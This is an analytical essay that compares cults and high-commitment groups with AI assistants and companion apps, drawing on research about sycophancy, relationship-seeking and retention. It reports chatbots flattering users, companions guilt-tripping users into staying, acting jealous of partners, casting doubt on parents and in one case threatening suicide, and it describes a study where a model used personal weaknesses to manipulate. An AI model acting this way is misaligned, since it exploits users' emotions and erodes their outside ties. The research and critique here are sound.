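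The bottom row corresponds to Zablocki's bribe and shows a weakness in his measure. Daniel would ask for the same bribe in the first and third years, although he stays in the first because he likes the life and in the third because leaving would be hard. The size of the bribe alone can't distinguish a contented member from a trapped one, so judging capture requires separate estimates of how life inside compares with life outside and of how hard the move itself would be.

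Daniel's calculation covers only one year, but the loss from leaving would occur once and the gain would recur every year. From the sixth year on, life outside is better by two points a year, so leaving would make up for the loss after three and a half years. He may not look that far ahead, or he may not believe he would gain anything if the group has taught him that people who leave suffer for it.

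A bond can also persist even when nothing makes it hard to leave. Suppose Daniel's friends had drifted away until life outside was worth only 2 to him. He would then choose to stay, because staying is worth 3. Measuring how much he has lost would require comparing his life now with the life he had before, since looking for barriers to leaving would not reveal the loss.

### Affection that comes and goes

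In Zablocki's account of re-education, members are alternately given and denied supposedly unconditional love, in a partly random pattern. The best-known source for the claim that this binds people more strongly than steady affection is research on domestic violence. In the 1980s the psychologists Donald Dutton and Susan Painter tried to explain why some women stayed attached to violent partners or went back to them. In their theory, traumatic bonds form only when one person has more power than the other and alternates between treating them cruelly and kindly.

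According to the theory, fear makes people want comfort, and an isolated victim may have nobody to turn to except the partner who caused it. When the partner becomes kind again, the victim feels intense relief and associates it with the partner. Because the kindness always returns eventually, each bad spell seems temporary, so waiting seems reasonable.

Dutton and Painter also drew on experiments on learning. An animal that has received food for only some of its lever presses will usually keep pressing longer after the food stops than one that received food every time. An animal used to unrewarded presses cannot easily tell when the food has stopped for good.

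The result with animals is well established, but it measures how long a behaviour continues after the reward stops, not attachment. The experiments also only withheld a reward, whereas the theory requires cruelty. The psychologist Harry Harlow came closer to testing the theory with infant monkeys, which clung to artificial mothers even when the mothers flung them away. His findings show that an attachment can survive mistreatment, but not that mistreatment makes it stronger.

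For adults, the most direct test is an interview study that Dutton and Painter published in 1993. They interviewed 75 women who had recently left abusive partners, then interviewed them again six months later. Women whose partners had alternated more between abuse and kindness tended to remain more attached. This supports the theory, but every woman in the study had been abused, so there was no comparison group that had received steady affection. The women also described their relationships from memory, and lingering attachment may have affected how they remembered the good periods. A proper comparison would require assigning people to abusive partners, which would be unethical.

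The evidence therefore makes it plausible that intermittent kindness helps keep people in abusive relationships. It does not show that intermittent affection generally binds people more strongly than steady affection, and applying that claim to high-commitment groups is mostly extrapolation. Kanter's communes do not settle the question either, because regular meetings and shared work are forms of steady contact.

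### How many members leave anyway

Many members leave, which suggests that these mechanisms are not very powerful. Robbins points out that such groups lack the coercive powers of a state and appear to have substantial voluntary turnover. If half of the people who join leave within two years at a steady rate, about 29% of the remaining members leave each year, and Barker's London joiners left somewhat faster than that. In the doomsday group, most members without relatives inside left even though it taught that the end was near.

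For a typical recruit, then, the pull to stay is fairly weak. This is consistent with Zablocki, who claims only that some members go through the full process. As his analysis would suggest, many people also leave early, before they have given up much.

However, departure rates that fall over time are poor evidence that a group is becoming harder to leave. Suppose that 60 of 100 new members are lukewarm and have a 50% chance of leaving in any year, while the other 40 are devoted and have a 5% chance. The group loses 32% of its members in the first year, 25% of the remainder in the second and 18% in the third. The rate falls because more of the lukewarm members leave early, even though each member's chance of leaving stays the same. To find out whether leaving has become harder, researchers would have to follow the same people and find some who stayed although their satisfaction had fallen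 below what they could expect outside.

The people who stay are a mixed group. Rubin and colleagues cite research that found residents of present-day communities to be among the happiest people anywhere, and a kibbutz study that found more satisfied members were more committed. Long membership alone is therefore not a sign of capture, even in a demanding group.

At the other extreme, groups hold some members very tightly. Barker's figures had done much to discredit the idea of irresistible recruitment, but Kent and Lindquist describe how Barker later interviewed a convicted terrorist whom others had groomed to be a suicide bomber. Barker concluded that social influences had controlled the woman's mind to an "almost irresistible and irreversible degree", and thought that something similar might happen to some members of closed communities. Barker had also met many members of seemingly authoritarian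 groups who insisted that they felt freer than before they joined. Some of them may have been right, but members who feel free may still find it hard to leave.

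## Applying the group research to an assistant, condition by condition

The people in the group research met other people, often moved in with them and sometimes gave them their savings. Ruth has done none of this with her assistant. The research applies to her only if the conditions that drew members in, or kept them, can also arise between one person and a program. The table shows how nine of these conditions apply to a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT and a companion app such as Replika.

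| Condition | General-purpose assistant | Companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Affective bond | For some users | Yes, the app sells it |
| Intensive interaction | Only for heavy users | Only for heavy users |
| Weakened outside ties | Not required, but may follow from use | Not required, but may follow from use |
| Arrival at a turning point | Depends on the user | Depends on the user |
| Sacrifice and investment | No sacrifice, some investment | No sacrifice, more investment |
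| Exit cost | Emotional only | Emotional, and some apps discourage leaving |
| Fellow members | No | No |
| Shared doctrine | Rarely | Rarely |
| A leader who gains | A company gains, but nobody leads | A company gains, but nobody leads |

### Conditions that an assistant can meet

A bond with a member and intensive interaction had the best support in the conversion studies. Users can grow fond of an assistant. In *Tool or Companion?*, Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) argue that a warm, personable design encourages people to treat both kinds of product as social beings. Yun and colleagues followed 22 adults, 13 of whom became more confident and forthcoming when the chatbot remembered details about them. One participant thought she had hurt the chatbot's feelings and wanted to make up for it.

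A bond with an assistant may have a different effect, however. Lofland and Stark's converts came to share their friends' opinions, which requires friends with opinions of their own. An assistant that mostly agrees with Ruth could keep her coming back without changing any of her opinions.

Few users come close to the intensity of communal life, where members often spent most of the day together. Yun's participants talked to the chatbot for about 75 hours in total, or less than three and a half hours each over several weeks, and they were paid to do it. Someone who talks to an assistant all evening, every evening, comes closer to that intensity, and neither kind of product prevents this.

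Whether someone is at a turning point when they start using an assistant depends on their life, not on the product. Converts' memories were poor evidence on this, although Greil and Rudy trusted them more about events, such as a move to another city, than about feelings. Chat histories are dated, so researchers could check whether heavy use began after a bereavement or a lost job.

On outside ties, an assistant is more like the respectable groups in Greil and Rudy's comparison than the stigmatised ones, since Ruth can use it and still work at the pharmacy. One respectable group, an occult one its researcher called the Church of the Sun, put little pressure on members to give up relationships with outsiders. Its members still had few close outside ties, apparently because they had never had many. The lonely people whom surveys find among heavy chatbot users may likewise have had few close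 ties before they started.

The last condition in the table is a leader who gains. Companies profit when users return, though Psychiatric Times (2025) goes further than the public evidence when it asserts that developers' highest priority has been to maximise engagement. Companies want subscriptions and attention rather than obedience, and they don't need Ruth to fall out with her sister. Users can also push a product towards flattery. In Nautilus' *Why You’re More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult*, the philosopher Lucy Osler recalls that OpenAI made ChatGPT less sycophantic with GPT-5, then partly reversed the change after users protested.

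### Where the comparison breaks down

An assistant's users usually don't form a community. Ruth will not meet other users, and nobody will shun her if she stops using the assistant. Much of what held Kanter's communes together is therefore missing, as are most of the relationships that Zablocki thought made leaving unbearable.

An assistant also makes no demands. KQED's *Are Chatbots Harming Our Relationships?* describes chatbots as attentive at all hours and never asking for anything. If people value what they have sacrificed for, as Kanter reasoned, that mechanism does not strengthen their commitment to an assistant. Users do invest in an assistant by telling it about their lives or shaping a companion's character over months. But this is a smaller investment than contributing a farm, and some users have copied a character from one company's model to another's.

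Ruth can leave immediately by closing the window. Yun's participants controlled when conversations began and ended, and one got annoyed and stopped after ten messages. When another tried to drop a topic, the chatbot answered, "Come on, that's it? I'm invested now", which startled him, but he could still leave. Ruth also has less to lose by leaving than Daniel, the invented commune member, who stood to lose his savings and his marriage. She would lose a comfort and a listener who knows her history. If she is captured, the more likely reason is that her life without the assistant has become emptier.

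Finally, groups teach a doctrine, whereas an assistant often takes up the user's beliefs. Dohnány and colleagues, writing in *Nature Mental Health*, describe how a user and a chatbot can amplify each other's beliefs. Their computer simulations show that this can happen, but not how often it does. Osler points out that an assistant has to take some personal statements on trust. If Ruth says she is nervous about tomorrow, the assistant can't check. It accepts a mistaken account of her sister in the same way, and every later reply may build on it. Other people who share someone's false belief still have their own experience of the world and may notice that something is wrong.

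The comparison also understates how much attention an assistant can give, since no group could give each person unlimited attention at any hour for almost no money. If one member of the Unification Church had looked after each guest for a single weekend, and about 4% of guests stayed for two years, each lasting recruit would have taken about 25 weekends of members' time, not counting anything after the workshop. An assistant isn't limited by members' time. If 100 million people used one and it captured only one in a thousand, that would still be 100,000 people.

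The attention can also be tailored more closely to the person. One of Yun's participants found the chatbot's memory unsettling because no friend would remember as much. In *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), language models tried to persuade another model that was playing a person. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for manipulative emotional appeals, on a scale from 0 to 2, rose from 1.29 to 1.77 when it knew the person's weaknesses, even though the goals were ethically neutral. The researchers had given the models a list of manipulative tactics to draw on, so ordinary assistants may not behave this way, but the experiment suggests that a model can use personal knowledge to manipulate.

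### Who draws the comparison, and who rejects it

Morgan Shipley, a scholar of new religious movements, asks in *The Guru in Your Pocket* (2026) whether AI could be the beginning of a new kind of religious movement, because people now bring it questions about grief, suffering and the meaning of their lives. In *Why AI resembles a charismatic religious leader*, Shipley adds that AI can be a charismatic figure without a stage, a church or disciples. This description fits the one-to-one relationship better than a comparison with communes does, although asking for advice about grief is a much smaller commitment than giving up a career.

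Osler stresses the differences between cults and chatbots. "I don't carry a cult tailored to agree with me in my pocket," she told Nautilus, but she does carry Claude. She thinks a delusion shared with other people usually takes effort or bad luck to develop, while a chatbot is always available and keeps the user at the centre of the conversation. An essay on worldecology.info (2026) suggests that communities of belief are breaking up into tiny units. The podcast episode *Part Two* goes furthest and argues that developers' decisions have allowed chatbots to recreate the dynamics of cult leadership by accident.

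Liu and colleagues tested eight AI models for 15 manipulative tactics, including "exploitative cult tactics", which they defined as love bombing followed by isolation, control of information and sleep deprivation. This was among the tactics the models used least, while they used deception and emotional appeals most. The result is weaker evidence against the comparison than it looks, because no human took part and the conversations lasted at most 15 turns, which leaves little time to shower someone with affection and then isolate them.

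Some specialists in cults reject the label "cult" even for the online groups that have formed around chatbots. Ryan (2025), in *CultNEWS101 Articles*, reports the cult researcher Matthew Remski's view that the best known of these groups is closer to a shared spiritual hobby. Mindplex's *AI chatbots spark shared mystical beliefs online* notes that AI pleases people where a cult would abuse them, though it also likens the chatbot to a personal, one-on-one cult leader. The theory of traumatic bonding requires cruelty to alternate with kindness, so it doesn't fit an assistant that is consistently pleasant.

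Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers accepted that bonds with these systems can be personally meaningful, but found that the studies did not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Capture, as defined here, requires neither, since someone can stay with an assistant because nobody else is left. But the review is a good reason not to assume that a user who talks about love or addiction is in the same state as a person attached to a parent or dependent on a drug.

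### Communities built on beliefs developed with chatbots

Some users have found others who share their beliefs. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), the software engineer Adele Lopez looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands. Typically, a user announced that an AI had "awakened", named it and began posting on its behalf, while the user's earlier interests faded from the account. Many of these AI characters wrote about spirals, recursion and their own consciousness, and Lopez called this quasi-religious outlook spiralism. It was almost absent before January 2025 and grew quickly that April, mostly among users of GPT-4o.

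Spiralism supplies several of the missing conditions. Users founded forums and Discord servers, where they met others with similar experiences. They had something like a doctrine, although Lopez was unsure how far they shared an ideology and how far the texts merely had similar themes. Some also took on work. About 30% of the cases in *Parasitic AI*, a later article by Lopez for the non-profit CivAI, involved a project such as writing a manifesto, campaigning for AI rights or spreading prompts that would produce more such characters. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of CivAI, describes something close to love bombing in The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into*. He says the chatbot makes users feel very special for having discovered its consciousness.

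Researchers have not settled where the doctrine comes from. Hansen thinks users and chatbots develop it together, and that people then post text that reproduces the same character elsewhere. Lopez found that it usually seemed to arise without such text. Anthropic had also seen conversations between copies of its model drift towards spiritual themes with no user involved. If Lopez is right, spiralism is an exception to the rule that assistants take up their users' beliefs.

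The fellowship seems weak, though. In *A Religion With No Church*, a commentary on reporting by The Verge, Brinsa (2026) notes that many of the accounts drew little or no response. And when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, about half of the accounts Lopez was tracking stopped posting about spirals. If fellow members had been the main reason these people stayed involved, more of them might have continued with another model. Some may have kept their beliefs and only stopped posting.

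Rejection by outsiders may push some users further into these communities. Greil and Rudy suggested that stigma might likewise reinforce converts' withdrawal from their ordinary roles, though they also thought the withdrawal might cause the stigma. Lopez observed that ordinary forums soon shut down the posts and that users often responded by creating their own forums. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* describes one forum that had been quietly banning such users. A user quoted by CivAI said they now talked almost only to AI because they had received cruel messages on another forum.

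Former cult members have formed groups, and similar groups now exist for people affected by chatbots. Michigan Public (2026) describes the Human Line, a support group that Etienne Brisson started after seeing what a chatbot had done to someone. Brisson wrote to about 25 people who had posted about similar experiences. Ten replied, and their accounts included six deaths or hospitalisations. People with terrible stories had the most reason to post and to answer, so these replies are as poor a guide to the typical user as deprogrammed members' accounts were to the typical Moonie.

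Lopez's evidence has a similar limit. The people affected often used psychedelics or a lot of cannabis, had a history of mental illness or brain injury, or were interested in mysticism, but Lopez had no comparison group of similar people who used chatbots without trouble. Lopez thought most cases were harmful, but also judged many to be rather benign. Treasure, who studies spiritual beliefs about AI, describes believers who show no signs of paranoia or delusion. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* gives Lopez's uncertain estimate of about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025. That would be a tiny share of chatbot users, so spiralism can't represent ordinary relationships like Ruth's.

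### Five predictions

If assistants attract and hold people in the way that groups do, researchers should find the following.

1. Stronger courting produces stronger attachment. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to versions of an assistant that differ only in how much they seek a relationship. Equal attachment to every version would count against the prediction. Attachment that fell once the courting became heavy would refute its simplest form, and this could well happen. Five of Yun's participants disliked the chatbot's claims to have done physical things such as making coffee, and one said that they spoiled the immersion.

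2. The effect grows with repeated contact, as the importance of intensive interaction suggests. The gap in attachment between people with a courting assistant and people with a neutral one should widen over the weeks. If it stays the same, or closes as the novelty wears off, the prediction fails. If both groups become more attached at the same rate, familiarity is doing the work and courting adds nothing to it. Even a widening gap would not establish capture, because people also grow fonder of a kind neighbour who keeps calling.

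3. Most people exposed are not captured, and those with few outside ties are more at risk. A high rate of capture among ordinary users would count against this, as would equal rates among isolated and well-connected people. Researchers have to count the ties before use begins, or they may mistake a result of the relationship for its cause. A higher risk would not make isolation a reliable test. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 new users have few ties and 5% of them are captured, compared with 1% of the other 8,000. That makes 100 isolated people and 80 with plenty of friends.

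4. Outside ties shrink with use. The group research gives this prediction the least support, since it was mainly stigmatised groups that cut members off. An assistant would more likely do it by taking up time, as when the second Ruth stopped ringing her friend at ten o'clock. It would count against the prediction if people whom researchers had assigned to heavy use saw their friends as often as those assigned to light use.

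5. Leaving becomes harder even as enjoyment falls. This comes closest to the definition of capture, and an ordinary friendship would not usually show it. It would be wrong if people simply stopped once they enjoyed the assistant less, or if those who found stopping hard were still getting as much from it as ever. Researchers could follow new users from the start, ask about enjoyment every few weeks and now and then have people go a week without the assistant, to see whether the break gets harder for those whose enjoyment has declined.

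## Measuring how an assistant validates, courts and holds on to its user

To test whether stronger courting produces stronger attachment, researchers first need to measure how strongly an assistant courts its user. They also need to measure how much it validates the user and how it responds when the user tries to leave. They can measure all three from the assistant's replies, before asking how anyone feels about them. The main difficulty is finding a baseline. Friends also take sides, show affection and protest when someone is about to leave, so a count of such replies means little unless we know how often a decent person would have given them.

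### Taking the user's side

Most early tests of sycophancy checked whether a model would agree with a false statement, such as "Nice is the capital of France". In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead measured approval of the user's own conduct. An assistant can flatter a user while contradicting them. For example, a user might write that they think they did something wrong, and the assistant might reply that they did what was right for them.

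Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from the Claude and Gemini families. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They kept only posts where the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong. Another language model, which they had checked against human raters, judged whether each reply affirmed what the user had done.

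In one case quoted by The Decoder, someone asked whether they had been wrong to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o answered that the person had done nothing wrong, praised their intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

On the requests for advice, people affirmed the user's action 39% of the time and the models did so about 87% of the time on average, a gap of 48 percentage points. The models sided with the writers of the Reddit posts in 51% of cases and affirmed 47% of the harmful acts. Cheng and colleagues summarise this as AI affirming users' actions "49% more often than humans", a figure that appears to be the average of the three gaps in percentage points. In relative terms, the models affirmed users more than twice as often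 as people did on the requests for advice.

The 51% could reflect poor judgement rather than flattery. Every writer in this set had lost the vote, so the human figure is zero by design, and any disagreement with the forum counts as siding with the user. A judge who tossed a coin would have sided with the writer in 50% of cases. To distinguish flattery from poor judgement, researchers would also need posts whose writers had won the vote. A flattering model would clear nearly all of those writers, while one judging at random would clear about half. The requests for advice provide better evidence of flattery, because people there approved of some actions and not others, and the models approved far more often. The forum's harshness probably doesn't explain the results, since they held up when Cheng and colleagues used the judgements of paid online raters.

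The percentages for advice and harmful acts leave out replies that took no side. For the median model, only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice produced a reply that clearly did or did not affirm the user's action. If this model affirmed 87% of those, it openly approved of the user in about 770 cases, or roughly a quarter of its answers to these requests. That share may be too low, since Cheng and colleagues found that people often read a neutral reply as approval. Developers have released newer models since then, so these percentages may not describe the assistant Ruth uses.

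### What one flattering conversation did

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. The sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial assistants did.

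After the live conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point (25%) more in the right, on a scale from 1 to 7, than those who had talked to the other model. They were about half a point (10%) less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The differences were larger for the imagined quarrels, at 43–62% and 21–28%, perhaps because people have firmer opinions about conflicts they have lived through. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

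People liked the replies that had this effect. They rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9–15% higher. In the live conversation, they also trusted the sycophantic model more and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. This is some evidence that validation brings people back, but an intention reported after one conversation does not establish a habit, let alone capture.

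The experiments also help separate validation from courting. One varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, and this made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In another, some participants were told that a person had written the reply. They trusted it more, but the flattery influenced them no more than it influenced people who thought the reply came from an AI. The effect came from the reply's verdict, so a developer could make an assistant sound colder without making it any less sycophantic.

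All three experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from approval making people more stubborn and how much from disapproval making them more willing to apologise. Suppose that people who had talked to nobody would have scored 5 for willingness to make amends. Scores of 4.5 after approval and 5 after disapproval would mean that approval caused the whole difference, whereas scores of 5 and 5.5 would mean that disapproval did. The difference would be half a point either way. Cheng and colleagues tried to write neutral replies, but readers tended to take them as approval.

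### Telling comfort from agreement

A high rate of affirmation shows that a model flatters people in general, but not that a particular reply was flattery. One way to judge a single reply is to ask whether it would still be fair if the other person's version were true. If Ruth's sister cancelled because her child was ill and she was too embarrassed to say she couldn't afford a sitter, it would still be fair to tell Ruth that her anger made sense, but not that her sister was selfish.

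Ruth could also describe the quarrel in a new conversation, this time as her sister would tell it. If the assistant again says that the sister telling the story is right and the other is wrong, it may be agreeing with whoever gives the account. One such result would not prove much, because the two accounts might differ in ways that justify different answers, but the same result in many quarrels would be hard to explain in any other way.

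A third check is whether the reply mentions the other person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic replies were significantly less likely to do so. They suggest that this may be how flattery reduces the user's wish to make amends, since it keeps attention on the user, but the analysis was exploratory.

Asking users whether their assistant is fair would be a poor way to measure sycophancy. Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when the models had only repeated the user's view. In one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective.

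Users' ratings have the same weakness, which helps to explain why OpenAI's small user trial did not reveal the problem with the GPT-4o update it released and soon withdrew in April 2025. People rate flattering replies as better, so a trial based on which version they prefer will tend to favour the more flattering one. A larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong result. The doubts of its expert testers were a better measure, because the testers were judging the model's behaviour.

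The case shows that this can happen in a very widely used product, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training on users' ratings. The evidence comes largely from OpenAI's own account, and outsiders can't tell how flattering the update would have been without the ratings. The rollback removed only the update, and GPT-4o itself remained available until OpenAI later withdrew it.

### How assistants court

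Relationship-seeking is harder to compare with human behaviour, because there are no forum verdicts on how friendly a reply should be. Kirk and colleagues instead compared models with one another, giving 100 test prompts to 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4.1 scored the replies for relationship-seeking on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points per year of release (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21).

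To give these scores a practical meaning, Kirk and colleagues also placed the models on the scale from their month-long trial with users, where 0 is the ordinary behaviour of Llama-3.1-70B and 1 is the most relationship-seeking version of it that they built. The median model released in 2025 scored 0.28.

The upward trend is clear, but it is less clear which behaviours account for it. The definition of relationship-seeking includes humour as well as claims to have feelings or a life outside the conversation. A model that merely became funnier could therefore score higher, although a joke seems much less likely to mislead users about the relationship than a claim to have missed them. The scores also depend on the judgement of a single AI model, GPT-4.1. If it tends to rate the style of newer models as friendly, that could explain some of the trend. Kirk and colleagues did have 297 people rate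 the different versions of Llama, and their ratings rose steadily as the versions became more relationship-seeking. This suggests that people can perceive the trait, but they did not rate the other models. Replies to separate test prompts also reveal little about behaviour that takes weeks to develop, such as gradual self-disclosure.

Real conversations can fill part of that gap. One group of researchers collected more than 17,000 chats with companion chatbots that users had posted on Reddit, and had a program score every message for eight emotions. The chatbots tended to reply with the emotion the user had just expressed, and when a user wrote something strongly emotional, the reply contained more of that emotion than the chatbot usually showed. Sadness in a user's message also tended to bring more optimism and less joy in the reply, much as it might from a supportive friend. Over whole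 conversations, the chatbots expressed somewhat more love and optimism, and less anger and disgust, than their users.

People often feel close to those whose emotions change with their own, so mirroring may well help a bond form. But mirroring is weak evidence of courting, because good listeners do it too and the researchers had no human conversations for comparison. Some of the match may also come from the subject matter. Even a perfunctory reply to someone whose dog has died will contain sad words, so a program that scores words will record shared sadness.

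The same researchers found sexual, violent, harassing or self-harm content in about 27% of the chats. They estimated that the chatbots played along with 60–70% of users' sexual and violent messages, and that refusals and deflections made up less than a tenth of the replies. Both estimates are rough, because the program that classified the replies matched human labels only 61% of the time. Many of the chats were also role-play in which the user had asked for a character who would play along. People tend to post screenshots of conversations that are funny, shocking or moving, so the 27% is not a reliable estimate of how many companion chats contain such material.

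### Companions that ask to be kept

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. Most participants used companion apps, but three had relationships with ChatGPT and others with Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok.

Several companions claimed to need their users. One young man wrote that he was tired of studying and asked how his companion was. It replied that his tiredness made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once he was busy or his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it, so the conversation turned from his needs to the chatbot's. A woman said good morning to her companion and told it that she loved it. It kept asking whether she really did or was only there because it met some need of hers. She swore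 that she did love it, but it still expressed doubt.

Chen and Hiniker also report that companions made their love conditional on what the user put into the relationship. One woman's AI boyfriend blocked her when they argued, and she had to win him back. The arguments used up her free messages for the day, and then she had to pay for more. The theory of traumatic bonding doesn't fit an assistant that is always pleasant, but it fits this companion rather better. We can't tell from her account whether the quarrels made her more attached.

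Some companions cast doubt on the other people in a user's life. When the same woman's parents did not support her going to a concert, her companion told her that they might not understand how much it meant to her, and promised to stay by her side even if nobody else understood. Another woman's companion acted jealous of her boyfriend. While she was visiting his city, it sent notifications to her phone asking why she was with a person instead of with it. It reacted slightly better when she started referring to her boyfriend as her best friend in the chats.

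The companions did not always discourage other relationships. One told a woman who wanted to meet people that it might be good for her to go, then added, "But until then, you always have me." A kind friend might say something similar. The remark would be worrying if it led her to stay in more often, but a transcript can't show whether it did.

In the most alarming case, a woman was dating an AI character that another user had based on a mentally ill character in a book. It insulted her, told her what not to wear to a party, and threatened to kill itself when she tried to end the relationship. The threat left her afraid to try another AI relationship, but she still ended this one. Six of the 16 participants had ended their relationships by the time of the study, so attempts to hold on to users often fail.

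Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to hold on to people. Their evidence shows what the companions wrote, but not where the behaviour came from. A company may have instructed its chatbot to be clingy, the creator of a character may have written jealousy into it, or the model may have followed the pattern of many love stories. The limit on free messages gives at least one company a reason to welcome quarrels, but it doesn't show that anyone planned them. Researchers could learn more by putting the same character on several apps, along with a mild one. If the mild character also became possessive on one of them, that app would be the more likely cause.

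The study had 16 participants, some of whom had already written publicly about their relationships, so it can't show how common any of this is. The researchers also asked for chats from particular moments, such as something memorable the couple had done together, and saw only what participants were willing to share. The excerpts may therefore leave out many uneventful conversations.

### Replies to a goodbye

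*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) measured how often companion apps try to delay a user's departure. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations on each of six popular apps. In each conversation, it chatted for four exchanges and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers classified the companions' replies.

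In the audit, 59% of farewells on PolyBuzz received an emotionally manipulative reply, compared with 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The widely quoted figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. The audit did not cover general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

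About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the companion. Others demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, described physically holding the user back or ignored the goodbye. Again there is no human comparison. The largest category consisted of replies like "You're leaving already?", which is an ordinary thing for a host to say to a guest. Excluding that category, 246 of the 1,000 replies from the first five apps still used some other tactic. Few hosts physically hold a guest back or say that they exist only for that person, so a rate of about 25% is still high.

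Users usually leave without saying goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues searched three collections of real chats for farewells and found them in 12%, 12% and 23% of conversations. If 37% of those farewells drew a manipulative reply, such replies would appear in about 4–9% of all conversations. This estimate is rough because the data on farewells and replies come from mostly different products. Farewells were more common in long conversations, and at some of the longest lengths, more than half of conversations contained one. Heavy users would therefore get such replies more often than the average suggests.

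De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes, told them to say goodbye and randomly varied the companion's reply. After the reply, participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows the results of both experiments.

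| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

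Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer than an ordinary farewell did. De Freitas and colleagues describe the increase as up to 14-fold, but only the number of messages rose by nearly that much, from a starting point near zero. Time spent rose at most about sixfold, or 82 seconds.

The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, participants repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they answered politely, sometimes reassuring the chatbot as they left. Some were angry, and anger led people to send more messages but not to stay much longer. The hint at one more thing worked mainly by making people curious. When De Freitas and colleagues repeated that part of the experiment with another 1,160 people, those who received the hint were more curious than the others but did not expect to enjoy continuing any more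 than the others did. This looks like a brief example of wanting without extra liking, though staying two minutes out of curiosity is not dependence.

The hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. If it relied on an existing bond, it should have worked better after the longer conversation, although ten extra minutes may be too little for a bond to grow. Many of these people would probably also have waited to hear what a stranger wanted to tell them.

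The researchers had also told participants to say goodbye, and those participants may have had nothing else to do just then. Someone who needs to catch a bus might respond differently. The ratings in the last column suggest that the needier replies could drive users away. The hint at one more thing held people longest without making them more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that tracked both measures would have good reason to keep using it. To learn whether any of these replies capture users, researchers would have to check whether people come back the next day and whether they are glad they did.

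### Delusional spirals

In the worst reported cases, an assistant validates a user's belief for days or weeks while the belief becomes steadily less realistic. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) is named after a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. Two of the researchers work in British mental health clinics and have seen something similar in patients developing psychosis or mania.

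The proposed mechanism is a feedback loop between the user's beliefs and the chatbot's agreement. Suppose a man suspects his colleagues of plotting against him and tells a chatbot that they stopped talking when he came in. The chatbot, which tends to agree, replies that this does sound suspicious. He takes the reply as confirmation from an outside source that seems knowledgeable and impartial, so his suspicion grows and he states it more firmly in his next message. Because a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, the stronger claim makes a stronger endorsement more likely, and the process repeats. If he also comes to regard the chatbot as the only one who understands him, he may stop talking to the people who could have told him he was mistaken.

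To see whether such a loop could occur, Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with varying levels of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personalities, which ranged from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. More paranoia in either the user or the chatbot increased paranoia in the other. This shows that a model can adapt to a paranoid conversation in an unhelpful way. It is an assumption that people would respond as the simulated user did, since a language model that tends to go along with what it reads may be much easier to lead than a person. The researchers had also told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia from the start, so the simulations don't show that an ordinary assistant would begin to do so by itself.

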